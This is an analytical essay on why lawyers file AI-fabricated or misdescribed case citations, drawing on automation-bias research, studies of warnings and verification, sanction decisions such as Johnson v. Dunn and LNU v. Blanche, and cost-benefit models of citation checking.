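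But the support check in the example takes four hours of reading, which can be more than a lawyer has before a deadline or more than a fixed fee will cover. This could explain some of the misdescribed authorities in Charlotin's database, but not all of them. Steven Howe said he worked for six hours on the CoCounsel draft in *Farris*, yet its errors remained. At the rates in the example, that was long enough to look up and read 20 authorities, with more than an hour left over.

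A lawyer who is short of time can also ask the court for more, or cite fewer cases. Citing 8 authorities instead of 20 would bring the total time for both checks below two hours. Leaving an unread case in the brief makes sense only to a lawyer who thinks the citation is probably right, and a deadline does not explain why the lawyer thinks so.

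## The explanation that people who know the risk still trust the output

A lawyer can know that AI systems invent cases and still see no reason to doubt a particular case. That knowledge is about AI in general, and nothing about the case on the screen looks invented. It has a plausible name, a volume and page number, and a holding that suits the argument. The lawyer could therefore sincerely agree with every warning about AI and still file the citation without checking it.

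This explanation would account for lawyers whom the others fit badly, such as Ellis, who had Lexis's warning to check, and Wilkins, whose clerk had just found Claude's invented quotations. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer whom the state's Supreme Court sanctioned in April 2026. After learning that he had cited a made-up precedent, he promised that it wouldn't happen again, then ended his next sentence by citing more cases that did not exist. Other professions have the same problem. *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI is shaping public discourse, contained more than half a dozen quotations that AI had fabricated or misattributed, as its author acknowledged in May 2026.

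### Errors of omission and commission

Research on this problem began with aircraft. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes how cockpit automation changed the crew's job from controlling the plane to monitoring a system and stepping in when it failed. People who monitor a machine tend to lose track of what is happening, so they may not step in when they should.

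In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called this automation bias and divided it into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's recommendation even though good evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had an automated aid that was usually right, and the others had only their instruments. People with the aid made both kinds of error and did worse at monitoring than people without it, although everyone could see the instruments, which were always correct.

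A lawyer makes an error of omission when they don't look up a cited case because an AI system supplied it and nothing seemed wrong. Most of the sanctioned lawyers describe something like this. A lawyer makes an error of commission by trusting the AI output despite evidence against the citation. Schwartz came close to this in *Mata* when he couldn't find *Varghese* and decided that it must be hard to obtain.

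A medical blogger at rdbruce describes nearly making the same mistake. Google's Gemini had supplied a reference to a journal article that the blogger could not find in PubMed or Google Scholar. The blogger first blamed the searches, and discovered that the article did not exist only after checking the journal itself. People can also abandon their own correct judgement, as participants in a drone-strike simulation did when a robot disagreed with them at random.

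Asking a lawyer to look up each case should prevent errors of omission, but perhaps not errors of commission, because in those the lawyer has already looked up the case and explained away the result.

### Why the output seems believable

Older automated aids mostly gave a warning or a number, but a chatbot also gives reasons. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* notes that a fluent explanation may make advice more credible even when the reasoning behind it is weak. Pearson and colleagues also point out that chatbots lack the signs of doubt that listeners notice in people, who tend to pause, stumble or rephrase when they are unsure. A junior lawyer with doubts about a case might hesitate when a partner asks about it, but an invented citation reads just like a real one.

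Asking the AI how sure it is may not help. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three AI systems 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked each for a verdict, a legal authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

| System | Wrong verdicts, out of 60 | Wrong verdicts with a confidence score of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 |
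| Meta AI | 19 | 19 |

In one answer, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, when the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice. The prompt may have inflated the systems' confidence scores, because it told each one to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. A user who relied on Meta AI's confidence scores to decide what to check would still have had no warning of any of its 19 mistakes.

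True statements also make the false ones around them more believable. A lawyer reading an AI draft will recognise some of the cases and may take them as a sign that the rest are sound. Spot checks can have the same effect. If one of a brief's 20 citations is false and the lawyer checks three at random, there is an 85% chance that all three are fine, and the lawyer will then feel more confident about a brief that still contains the error.

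Trust also grows with use. *AI and the PI*, an article about AI in scientific research, argues that repeatedly deferring to a tool reduces scrutiny and may erode the judgement needed to recognise bad output. Sophie Nightingale, one of Pearson's co-authors, told Scientific American that people who don't check never get to "the ground truth" and so have no reason to question the tool. Ellis used the Lexis product for months without trouble, which fits this description.

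The rdbruce post adds the economist Sam Peltzman's idea that people take less care when they feel safer. A doctor who sees AI as a safeguard may review its work less critically. A lawyer who runs a brief through an AI citation checker could take less care for the same reason, as Mostafavi may have done in *Noland*.

### How better tools can make checking feel pointless

Suppose checking a citation takes 14 minutes, as in the earlier example of a brief with 20 authorities, and errors are independent. As the tool improves, a lawyer has to work much longer to find each error.

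| Share of citations that are false | Average checking time per error found | Chance that an unchecked brief has at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 hours 20 minutes | 88% |
| 1% | 23 hours 20 minutes | 18% |
| 0.1% | 233 hours | 2% |

With the worst of these tools, checking finds an error in almost every brief, so lawyers quickly learn not to skip it. If only 1% of citations are false, a lawyer who checks briefs with 20 citations each will find nothing wrong in about four out of five. Checking can then easily seem a waste of time, even though nearly one brief in five contains a false citation. Even at 0.1%, a lawyer who files 50 such briefs unchecked has about a 63% chance of filing at least one false citation.

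The effect on courts depends on how much lawyers relax:

False citations filed = citations × error rate × share left unchecked

Suppose an AI tool produces 10,000 citations and 10% of them are false. If lawyers check 95% of all citations, and every check works, 50 of the 1,000 false ones reach the court. Now suppose the error rate falls to 1% and lawyers, reassured, check only 30%. The tool produces 100 false citations and 70 reach the court, so the court receives more false citations than it did when the tool was less accurate.

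These figures show only that this can happen. Charlotin told Scientific American in 2026 that the number of decisions had levelled off at around 350 to 400 a quarter, after seeming to grow exponentially until the previous autumn. If lawyers have been checking less, the drop has not been large enough to keep the number of cases that courts notice rising as fast as before. Lawyers could still be checking less for misdescribed authorities, which courts are more likely to miss.

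### Alimardani's law students

The best-known study of this problem among people trained in law comes from Armin Alimardani, who taught an elective on law and emerging technologies at the University of Wollongong in Australia. The students had to write a policy submission to government on the legal and ethical issues of autonomous vehicles. Alimardani encouraged them to use AI and ran sessions where they practised writing prompts, recognising the tools' limits and verifying output, and received feedback. They also had to hand in a note reflecting on how they had used AI.

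Of the 72 students enrolled, 28 let Alimardani study their assignments. The resulting paper, *Borderline disaster* (2025), reports that a notable portion of the assignments included fabricated or inaccurate material from AI despite the training. According to Alimardani's account in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, completely invented sources were rare. More often, the source was real but did not contain what the student claimed.

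One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas. The source's prediction applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another student used AI to summarise a source and wrote that Caterpillar's self-driving trucks had moved more than five billion tons of material in 2021–22. The source contains the tonnage but not the period. Both citations would have passed a check that the source exists, and the second might even have passed a quick check that the source supports the claim, because the tonnage does appear in it.

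Alimardani suggested verification drift as one possible explanation. The University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale* describes it as a process in which users start out knowing that AI makes mistakes and that they need to check its output, but as they read, the output's authoritative tone and polish persuade them that it is reliable and that checking is unnecessary. In *LSJ*, Alimardani adds that people who only ask whether the text "makes sense" are likely to drift, because language models are designed to write text that does.

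The study gives good evidence that training of this kind does not stop everyone from handing in unchecked material. It gives much weaker evidence for the drift, because a researcher would have to observe the same person checking carefully at first and less carefully later. A finished assignment can show that a claim doesn't match its source, but a student who never intended to check could hand in the same text. The study also had no comparison group writing without AI, and students can overstate what a source says without using AI. The 28 students who agreed to take part may have been more or less careful than the other 44.

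Alimardani's experience as a marker complicates the explanation further. Alimardani knew the risk, had taught a class about it, and had no obvious reason to want the claims to be true, but still missed several of the errors at first. Finding them took hours of comparing each claim with its source. Part of the problem is that a false description of a source often contains no visible sign that it is false, so a reader who doesn't open the source can miss the error without trusting AI too much.

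### What warnings change

If people fail to apply what they know, reminding them just before they use the tool might help. Researchers at Boston University tried this with students, Scientific American reports. They warned the students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for such tasks. Students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students verified those answers.

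Some students said they already trusted AI to do mathematics. Others said the time limit, meant to imitate real deadlines, made them check less often. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, concluded that competing pressures and trust in AI on certain tasks had "overridden" the message. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of misplaced trust and lack of time, and Scientific American gives no figures for either.

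The result is somewhat encouraging for lawyers because the warning worked when the task was checking a summary of an academic source, which is much more like checking a case than solving a mathematics problem is. The warning failed on the mathematics task, which suggests that people combine a warning with what they already believe about each use of AI. Aarons's trust in a chatbot's summary of a transcript would fit this pattern.

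*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, that directly tested the gap between general and specific trust. Some participants read a warning before they saw a misleading article written by AI. In the second experiment, the 301-word warning explained, among other things, that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and research studies. In both experiments, the warning reduced people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A short disclaimer like those on many websites had no effect either.

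This is close to what the explanation predicts for lawyers. A training course may make them more suspicious of AI without making them less likely to believe the next paragraph it writes. But the article influenced people whether they thought a human or an AI had written it, so they may have been responding to the persuasive text and not to its source.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a similar result with high-school seniors. The students solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time, and reading a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not reduce this over-reliance.

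*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advisers that organisations offer to customers, patients and others, helps to explain such results. It points out that people may know an answer needs checking and still rely on it. According to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say*, the review found that warnings about hallucinations had weak and mixed effects. A warning works only if the user doubts the answer, checks it properly and acts on the result. Wilkins did all of this once, with his clerk's help, but did not check the corrected draft.

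### Do people trust AI more than they trust other people?

The word "automation" implies that people defer to a machine in a way they would not defer to a person. Pearson and colleagues tested this with 295 people recruited online. Each participant looked at 80 images of faces, half real and half computer-generated, and had to say which were real. Every face came with guidance that participants believed was from either an AI or other people. The guidance was wrong half the time.

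Participants agreed with the AI guidance on an average of 48.4 faces out of 80 and with the human guidance on 46.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. They followed the guidance on about 30 of the 40 faces where it was correct and about 17 of the 40 where it was wrong. Their accuracy was 66%, compared with 67% for people in earlier research who had no guidance. On these measures, the study found no automation bias.

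It did find that, among people who received AI guidance, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Each extra point on a five-point attitude scale went with a drop of 0.19 in a standard measure of this ability, on which the group averaged 0.87. The researchers found no such effect among people who received human guidance. Nightingale told Scientific American that AI guidance therefore has "a quite specific ability to engender biases".

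That is a strong conclusion to draw from this evidence. The effect appeared in the questions about negative views of AI but not in those about positive views. Also, a significant result in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ. Still, the finding suggests that someone enthusiastic about AI may be a poor choice to check its work.

The participants could see the face and compare it with the guidance without any extra work. A lawyer reading a draft sees only the AI's account of a case and has to open the case to find any evidence against it. The experiment therefore tests whether people will overrule bad advice when they can see the evidence. It shows little about whether they will look for evidence, which most of the sanctioned lawyers failed to do.

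### The Indian survey

John and colleagues also surveyed 380 law students in India. About 42% had come across fabricated citations several times, 37% occasionally and 21% never. Students who had come across them several times rated how often they checked AI citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who never had.

Perhaps seeing a fake case teaches people to check in a way that hearing about one does not. This would fit the idea that trust grows from a run of apparent successes, since one obvious failure would break the run. It would also mean that fewer people would learn to check as tools improve and produce fewer fake cases. But checking could equally be what leads students to see fake cases, since those who look up more citations will find more of the fake ones. The survey asked about checking and seeing fake cases at the same time, so it can't show which came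 first.

In the same survey, 81.6% of the students knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court can lead to contempt proceedings, and 52.6% said they checked AI output only "sometimes". At least 130 of the 380 students must therefore have known about the penalty and still not checked consistently, even if every student who did not know about it was among those who checked only sometimes. Most students (71.1%) had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI, so those who knew about the penalty did not necessarily know how to avoid it.

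All of this evidence comes from students' self-reports, and people are not very good at reporting how they use AI. In the Lancaster experiment, participants who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only about 50 faces out of 80. It is also easy to say that checking matters. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verification, but they reported less improvement in judging whether an output was accurate. One of them had at first accepted a wrong answer about an unfamiliar point of tax law.

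Selective checking seems to be normal among other users as well. Of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% said they always verified what an AI told them, 51% said it depended on the situation and 11% said they never did. A quarter said they decided whether to check based on how serious the consequences of an error might be. Lawyers who follow that rule should check a court filing more than almost anything else they write, so those who skip the check must be using some other rule, such as checking only citations that look doubtful.

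### Telling misplaced trust from carelessness

Few of these studies observed practising lawyers, and most of the participants were students. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* cites several studies in which people experienced at a task valued an algorithm's output less than novices did, so a litigator who has read thousands of decisions may be harder to fool than a student writing about driverless cars. But expertise does not protect people completely. Pearson and colleagues describe research on people who match fingerprints using automated systems that rank the candidates. These users too often accept wrong matches at the top of the list and reject correct ones further down.

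Carelessness is a more serious rival explanation, because either carelessness or automation bias can lead a lawyer to cite a case without opening it. A careless lawyer would skip the check whoever supplied the citation, while a lawyer with automation bias would check a colleague's research but not the AI's. Court records rarely allow this comparison, because judges look at one filing and seldom ask how the lawyer checked other filings. The limited evidence often points to weak checking in general. Sullivan & Cromwell's review missed human errors as well as AI errors, and the critic on Slaw claimed that many litigators were citing cases they hadn't read long before ChatGPT.

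Errors of commission, in which someone finds a problem and still believes the machine, would be better evidence of misplaced trust, because carelessness does not explain them. Schwartz's failed search for *Varghese* is the clearest example among the lawyers, but by his own account he did not know that ChatGPT could invent cases. Wilkins knew what Claude could do, but he had no evidence against the second draft in particular because he never reviewed it. Misplaced trust would explain his failure well, but so would being tired of the brief and wanting to file it.

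An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could give practising lawyers the same draft brief with a few false citations, tell half that an AI wrote it and half that a junior colleague did, and record which cases they open. If lawyers opened fewer cases when they believed an AI wrote the draft, the problem would be automation bias. The Lancaster results give some reason to expect no difference. If there were none, the lawyers' mistake would be to trust any draft that looks finished, and AI would matter mainly because it produces such drafts quickly and without anyone having read the cases.

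## Whether the explanations are causes or excuses

Some judges and lawyers see these explanations as excuses offered to win leniency. They think the real cause is that some lawyers cite cases they haven't read. In their view, lawyers did this before AI, and AI only made it harder to hide.

### Citing unread cases before AI

In *Let's stop blaming the hallucinations and focus on the real problem* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026), a former clerk to a federal judge blames lawyers who are too busy, too lazy or too incompetent, and says AI "just automated" the fake citation. Long before ChatGPT, the clerk looked up the cases that lawyers cited and found real ones that "had nothing to do with the argument being made".

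Nicole Black, a New York lawyer, writes in Above the Law that judges used to give lawyers the benefit of the doubt, assuming that they had misread a case or mistyped a citation. Misreading can't explain a citation to a case that doesn't exist, and Black quotes David Horan, a magistrate judge in Dallas, who wrote that a lawyer who submits fake cases "clearly has not read those nonexistent cases". On this view, the source of a false citation hardly matters. Hoeflich (2026), in *AI & Sanctions*, quotes the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn*, who wanted a penalty to fit sham citations "whether generated by artificial or human intelligence".

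Some evidence suggests that the habit of filing unchecked work is old. In 2018 the New York City Bar issued an ethics opinion on lawyers who copy from other people's briefs. It found that copying without credit is not in itself deceptive, but that the lawyer who files the copy can't rely on the earlier author to have followed the rules. Kevins (2026), in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, applied this opinion to a lawyer, Kiousenterlis, who had cited two non-existent cases. Kiousenterlis denied using AI and said she had pasted another lawyer's brief from Westlaw into her own without checking it. She conceded that one false quotation appeared only in those two briefs. Judge Kevins doubted that Kiousenterlis had found the brief without AI, and also thought that relying on a convincing AI answer would be "maybe even slightly less offensive" than what Kiousenterlis had admitted.

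Opposing lawyers often don't read the cases either, although they have good reason to look for mistakes. ABA Journal reports that a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations, which turned out to be invented. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, Judge LaSalle was saddened that lawyers had cited cases that don't exist and that opposing lawyers hadn't read them. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi fee dispute described by Steptoe, both sides filed invented citations.

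None of this shows how common the habit was. Liu and colleagues found a judge discussing a made-up citation in 2009, but they describe such fabrications as rare before language models. Their software also found more than ten citation errors in appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, but these were typos, which a lawyer who has read the case can easily make. The clerk's memories are better evidence of whether lawyers read the cases they cited, but they come from one judge's chambers.

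### What a lawyer gains by pleading ignorance

The written answers are a biased sample of what lawyers think. Lawyers who skip the same checks and aren't caught don't appear in Charlotin's database and never have to explain themselves. Those who do explain are trying to reduce a penalty. They have a reason to say they didn't know, which admits a gap in their training, because saying they knew and didn't bother would be close to admitting bad faith.

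A judge therefore learns little from a plea of ignorance. Suppose half of the lawyers who get caught didn't know that AI invents cases, and the other half knew and took the chance. If all the ignorant lawyers plead ignorance, and so do 80% of the others, a judge who hears the plea should raise the estimated chance that it is true from 50% to only about 56%.

Few lawyers defend their indifference in court, but the defence lawyer in *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, came close when he estimated at oral argument that 90% of his citations were accurate. He had cited at least 23 fabricated authorities across five filings. Above the Law attributes his $5,000 sanction to his refusal to take responsibility. The New York State Bar Association notes that he cited many of the fabricated authorities after learning of the problem, so the remark was not the only reason for the amount. Lawyers may be franker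 outside court. The sanctioned Hawaii lawyer told 404 Media that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it is only a problem if they get caught.

### Two reviews of how lawyers respond

*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 of the most recent resolved American cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database. A stricter sample included only those with a meaningful connection to AI, a final outcome and enough information to judge how the lawyer behaved after the error came to light. Nearly every error that mattered greatly to the case led to serious consequences. Serious consequences were also substantially more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, shifted blame or made new errors after being told of the problem, and markedly less common when they admitted it promptly.

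This is a correlation, and lawyers who confess at once may have less to hide. Judges also decide both whether an explanation is misleading and how severe the penalty is, so a judge's low opinion of a lawyer could influence both decisions. Even so, the pattern matches what judges say they do.

Ars Technica reviewed 23 cases in which judges had sanctioned lawyers, and found that the typical fine was $1,000. In many of the cases, judges said the simplest way to limit the damage was to immediately admit using AI, show humility, report the error to the relevant legal bodies and take a class. Many lawyers instead gave excuses that no judge believed. The review covered only sanctioned lawyers, so it would have missed any whose excuses spared them a sanction.

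Some of these lawyers themselves undermined the usual excuses. One, objecting to paying for her opponents' time, argued that typing a citation into Lexis or Westlaw takes only 7.6 seconds. At that speed, typing 20 citations would take about two and a half minutes. An Illinois lawyer, William Panichi, admitted that he had "barely" done any personal work on an appeal while defending a higher fee for it. The court made him give up the $6,925.62 he had received and pay a $1,000 penalty.

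Both reviews suggest that admitting the error and the use of AI reduces the penalty, but neither suggests that being honest about why nobody checked does. A lawyer who wants the lightest penalty therefore has an incentive to promptly admit using AI and then claim not to have known it could invent cases, whether or not that is true.

### Vertigo, malware and a missing draft

Judges can test some explanations against other evidence. Innocent Chinweze, the New York lawyer who blamed "Westlaw supported by Google Co-Pilot", was suing a tenant for his landlord clients when he filed a document in April 2025 that cited seven non-existent cases. Asked to explain, he blamed his ignorance of AI, an illness that caused vertigo and confusion, and malware that had supposedly changed the cases in his draft. At the hearing he also said he had been rushing. The judge in *Idehen v Stoute-Phillip*, Thermos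 (2025), compared these claims with the evidence he could produce and what he did next.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What the judge found |
|---|---|---|
| Malware changed the citations | The original draft | He never produced it, and dropped the claim after lunch |
| Illness | A diagnosis or medical records | He provided neither |
| Haste | A short deadline | He did the research on 9 April and filed on 21 April |
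| He didn't know AI could invent cases | More careful work once he knew | His next filing contained summaries apparently written by AI |

By the time of that next filing, Chinweze knew that AI could invent cases. All ten cases he cited were real, and he attached the full text of eight, but none of them supported the points he cited them for. He cited *Revis v. Schwartz* as a ruling about tenants, but it concerned a former football player's dispute with a company he had hired for legal services. The document included three notices that AI had helped write some of the summaries and that users should read the full case.

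The lawyer's plea of ignorance can explain the invented cases, and Judge Thermos found the lawyer's original account of using Copilot credible. But ignorance can't explain why he later misdescribed decisions he had attached himself. He also admitted that he hadn't read the cases his opponent cited, a failure that had nothing to do with trusting AI.

Judge Thermos fined Chinweze $1,000 and referred him to a disciplinary committee. The judge wrote that the fine alone would probably have been enough if Chinweze had admitted using Copilot, said he didn't know it could produce fake cases, and apologised. Hell Gate's *Queens Judge Fines Landlord's Attorney For Using 'Incoherent' AI Slop* reports that he still claims he was hacked, but says he "should have caught it".

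### The typing errors in LNU v. Blanche

In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit examined a simpler excuse. Mike Sethi, an immigration lawyer in California, had filed an asylum brief with two invented cases and two false quotations. The government's lawyers didn't point them out. Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the invented cases while preparing for oral argument, and Sethi asked the court to correct them as "typographical errors".

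| Citation in the brief | Citation Sethi said he had intended |
|---|---|
| *Eduardo v. Garland*, 28 F.4th 742 (2022) | *Udo v. Garland*, 32 F.4th 1198 (2022) |
| *Lay v. Holder*, 729 F.3d 962 (2013) | *Lai v. Holder*, 764 F.3d 1098 (2014) |

A typist would have had to get the name, volume and page wrong in both citations, and the year in one. The replacement cases should also have supported the brief's arguments, but they didn't. The brief cited *Eduardo* to show that reports on conditions in a country can support an asylum seeker's fears. *Udo* mentions such reports once, to say that those in another case had little value as evidence. The judges concluded that the lawyers had looked for the closest real cases to cover up where the false ones came from. They also found *Eduardo*, with the same volume and page, in another of Sethi's briefs. Someone may have copied the invented case from one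 brief to the other, out of the old habit of reusing citations.

At oral argument, Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was "possible". He and Sethi eventually accepted that it was probable. Law graduates without licences wrote the firm's legal arguments, and the two lawyers stated that they "do not normally vet citations" when reviewing them. The judges called this "an extraordinary confession". The admission is better evidence of carelessness than most of what lawyers say in these cases, because it describes the firm's normal practice and did little to help them.

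The judges fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before the court for six months. They wrote that there is "no upside to denying the use of generative AI", and that an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty. That is good advice for a lawyer the court already suspects, but it may not hold for one nobody has questioned. The government had missed the invented cases, and the excuse would have worked if the judges had accepted the correction without asking about AI.

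### Other tests, and what they leave out

Judges often demand documents. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes a case in which judges told two lawyers to supply every cited case with the quotations highlighted, identify who wrote the briefs, disclose any use of AI and explain how they checked citations. The lawyers didn't give a substantive answer. In Louisiana, a judge asked for the research history of the lawyer who had blamed Westlaw Precision, and according to Ars Technica she eventually agreed that Westlaw had not generated the false citations.

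Some lawyers also say that someone filed the wrong draft. One lawyer in ABA Journal's *Lawyers for MyPillow CEO sanctioned over fake citations and draft brief explanation* said that his co-counsel had done this while he was in Mexico with limited internet access. Judge Wang found his attempt to shift responsibility troubling. The lawyer said that fake citations were a departure from his normal practice, but he had "quietly filed" corrections of non-existent cases in a second lawsuit. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes lawyers who blamed a law clerk for filing an earlier version. The judge called this a "blame game" and noted that the lawyers had never addressed their own duty to read the cases.

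Unchecked AI use is harder to excuse once a lawyer has been put on notice. Public Personnel Law's *Attorney sanctioned after including AI generated hallucinations* (2025) quotes a New York judge's complaint that a lawyer had relied on unvetted AI "to defend his use of unvetted AI". Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that a federal judge entered judgment against a lawyer's client after three separate instances of false citations.

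These tests detect lies better than they identify causes. The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its errors whatever their source, so a judge who knows that the lawyer didn't read the cases has little legal reason to ask why.

### What carelessness leaves unexplained

Carelessness describes what these lawyers did, but it is a weak explanation if the unchecked filing is the only evidence for it. It also can't explain the timing. If lawyers have long cited cases they hadn't read, something else, probably AI, must account for the growth from rare fabrications to more than two thousand matters in Charlotin's database.

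General carelessness also doesn't explain why some lawyers check selectively. In *Lacey*, Keian Vahedy looked up the cases he had found himself but not the ones in a colleague's outline. A generally careless lawyer would have skipped both. The former clerk recalls that large firms rarely cited irrelevant cases, so an old habit of sloppiness is also a poor explanation for the errors at Sullivan & Cromwell, which had both AI training and a separate citation review. Even a court can make mistakes when checking citations. The Fourth Circuit's (2026) notice asking a lawyer to explain his citations mistakenly listed a real case as non-existent.

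An Alabama case in the Ars Technica review shows that calling a lawyer "careless" can leave out relevant circumstances. James Johnson, a lawyer paid from public funds, said he was caring for a relative in hospital when he had to draft a filing in a hurry. He had free access to Fastcase but found opening it in a separate window on his laptop "tedious". He used an AI tool called Ghostwriter Legal because it was already open beside his document in Microsoft Word. He said he knew that ChatGPT was unreliable but didn't expect the same of other legal tools. Judge Terry Moorer noted that the product information named ChatGPT as the default program, and fined him $5,000. Johnson has appealed, calling the findings plainly wrong.

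Johnson was careless, but if his account is true, he was also tired, short of time and mistaken about the tool. The habit of not reading cases explains misdescribed authorities better than invented ones. Lawyers could cite real but irrelevant cases for years without anyone noticing, but even a lawyer who expected to get away with not reading a case would want it to exist. To explain why the lawyer assumed it did, we need to know what they believed about the tool or colleague that supplied it.

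### Audits and research logs

A random audit of court filings would avoid both biases in the record, because it would include briefs that nobody had complained about and wouldn't rely on lawyers' explanations. Auditors could take briefs from before 2022 and from today and read every case cited in them. If lawyers were already citing cases without reading them, the older briefs should contain many real cases that don't support the argument. If the older briefs are mostly sound, AI has changed how lawyers work as well as the kind of mistakes they make.

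Reading the cases cited in 200 briefs would take 800 hours, at 20 citations per brief and 12 minutes per case. Software could narrow the search, but people would have to review its results. The GPT-5 system that Liu and colleagues tested found 84% of the errors in their sample, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

An audit would show how often lawyers cite cases that don't support their arguments, but not why. To learn why, researchers would need logs of what each lawyer opened before filing, such as the research history the Louisiana judge requested. The logs would show whether a lawyer skipped only the cases the AI supplied or opened almost none of the cases cited, which court records rarely show. Lawyers might object that their research history reveals their strategy. A log also can't show that a lawyer read what they opened. Chinweze's log, for example, might have shown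 that he opened all eight decisions he attached, including the one about the football player.

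## Which causes sanctions can change

Judges have to choose penalties without the audits and research logs that would show why lawyers skipped their checks. The reason matters because a penalty that works on one cause may do nothing about another. A large enough fine should deter a lawyer who knows the risk and skips the check to save four hours of reading, but it gives a lawyer who is certain the cases are real no reason to check.

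### Two views of whether penalties work

Wenjun Cao, an independent researcher, thinks sanctions are already working. In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), Cao argues that people check AI output only while they expect the benefit to at least match the effort. Cao thinks it no longer does in parts of science. Of 300 submissions examined from a 2026 machine-learning conference, at least 50 contained fabricated citations that several expert reviewers had missed. In law, sanctions, malpractice claims and lost reputation keep the stakes high, and Cao concludes that lawyers now check AI-drafted briefs because the consequences of not checking outweigh the effort.

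Cao's evidence about law consists of penalties, such as the *Mata* sanctions and a Pennsylvania court's order that lawyers certify their use of AI. These show that courts made it riskier to file unchecked AI output, but not how many lawyers began checking it in response, and Charlotin's database lists hundreds of lawyers who did not check.

Judge Anna Manasco came close to the opposite conclusion in *Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025). Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing the former head of Alabama's prison system. The defendant's lawyers at Butler Snow filed two routine motions containing five false citations. Matthew Reeves, a partner, had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points and added them to drafts by William Cranford. Cranford read the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. William Lunsford,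 who led the practice group, skimmed one motion and never saw the other. All three lawyers apologised.

Manasco reviewed earlier AI cases, where most individual fines were between $500 and $5,000, and decided that another fine would not be enough. If fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar. They also had to send her order to every lawyer at their firm, and to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. The lawyers had access to Westlaw, and their firm had warned them about AI in June 2023. Reeves admitted that he knew the firm's policy and broke it.

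In *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), Ralph Artigliere, a retired judge, and William Hamilton, a law professor, say they think she went too far. They point out that two of the three lawyers didn't know anyone had used ChatGPT, that the motions stated the law correctly, and that the other side lost little beyond the time it spent exposing the errors. In *Lacey*, where the lawyers had arguably been more careless, the special master penalised the firms and spared the individuals. Artigliere and Hamilton would match the penalty to the harm, each lawyer's fault and how the lawyer responded, and they warn that severe penalties could discourage lawyers from using valuable tools.

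They object mainly on grounds of fairness, but an unfair penalty can still deter. They also doubt that "messaging" through harsh sanctions works, and whether it does depends on how lawyers weigh the risk.

### When a check is worth its cost

Manasco wanted a sanction that would make this misuse of AI "unprofitable". A simple model shows what that would take. Suppose a lawyer cares only about money and checks a brief when

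cost of the check < p × d × L

Here p is the chance that the brief contains an error the check would find, d is the chance that someone detects the error and a court acts on it, and L is what the lawyer then loses, including fees, clients and any fine. The lawyer acts on their beliefs about these numbers, which may be far from the truth.

If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the existence check for the earlier brief with 20 authorities takes 40 minutes and costs $200, while the support check takes four hours and costs $1,200. If there is a 20% chance of an invented case, a 50% chance that a court catches it and a $5,000 loss when it does, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $500, so the existence check is worth its $200 cost.

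The support check costs more than the loss it can be expected to prevent. Suppose the chance of a misdescribed authority is higher, at 30%, but the chance that anyone notices is only 20%, because the opponent or the judge would have to read the case. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $300, a quarter of what the check costs.

| Check | Lawyer's estimate of p | d | Loss at which the check pays |
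|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 20% | 50% | $2,000 |
| Support | 30% | 20% | $20,000 |
| Existence | 1% | 50% | $40,000 |
| Support | 1% | 20% | $600,000 |

These probabilities are invented, but the lowest error rate Liu and colleagues found for ChatGPT would give a probability close to 20% for a brief with 20 citations.

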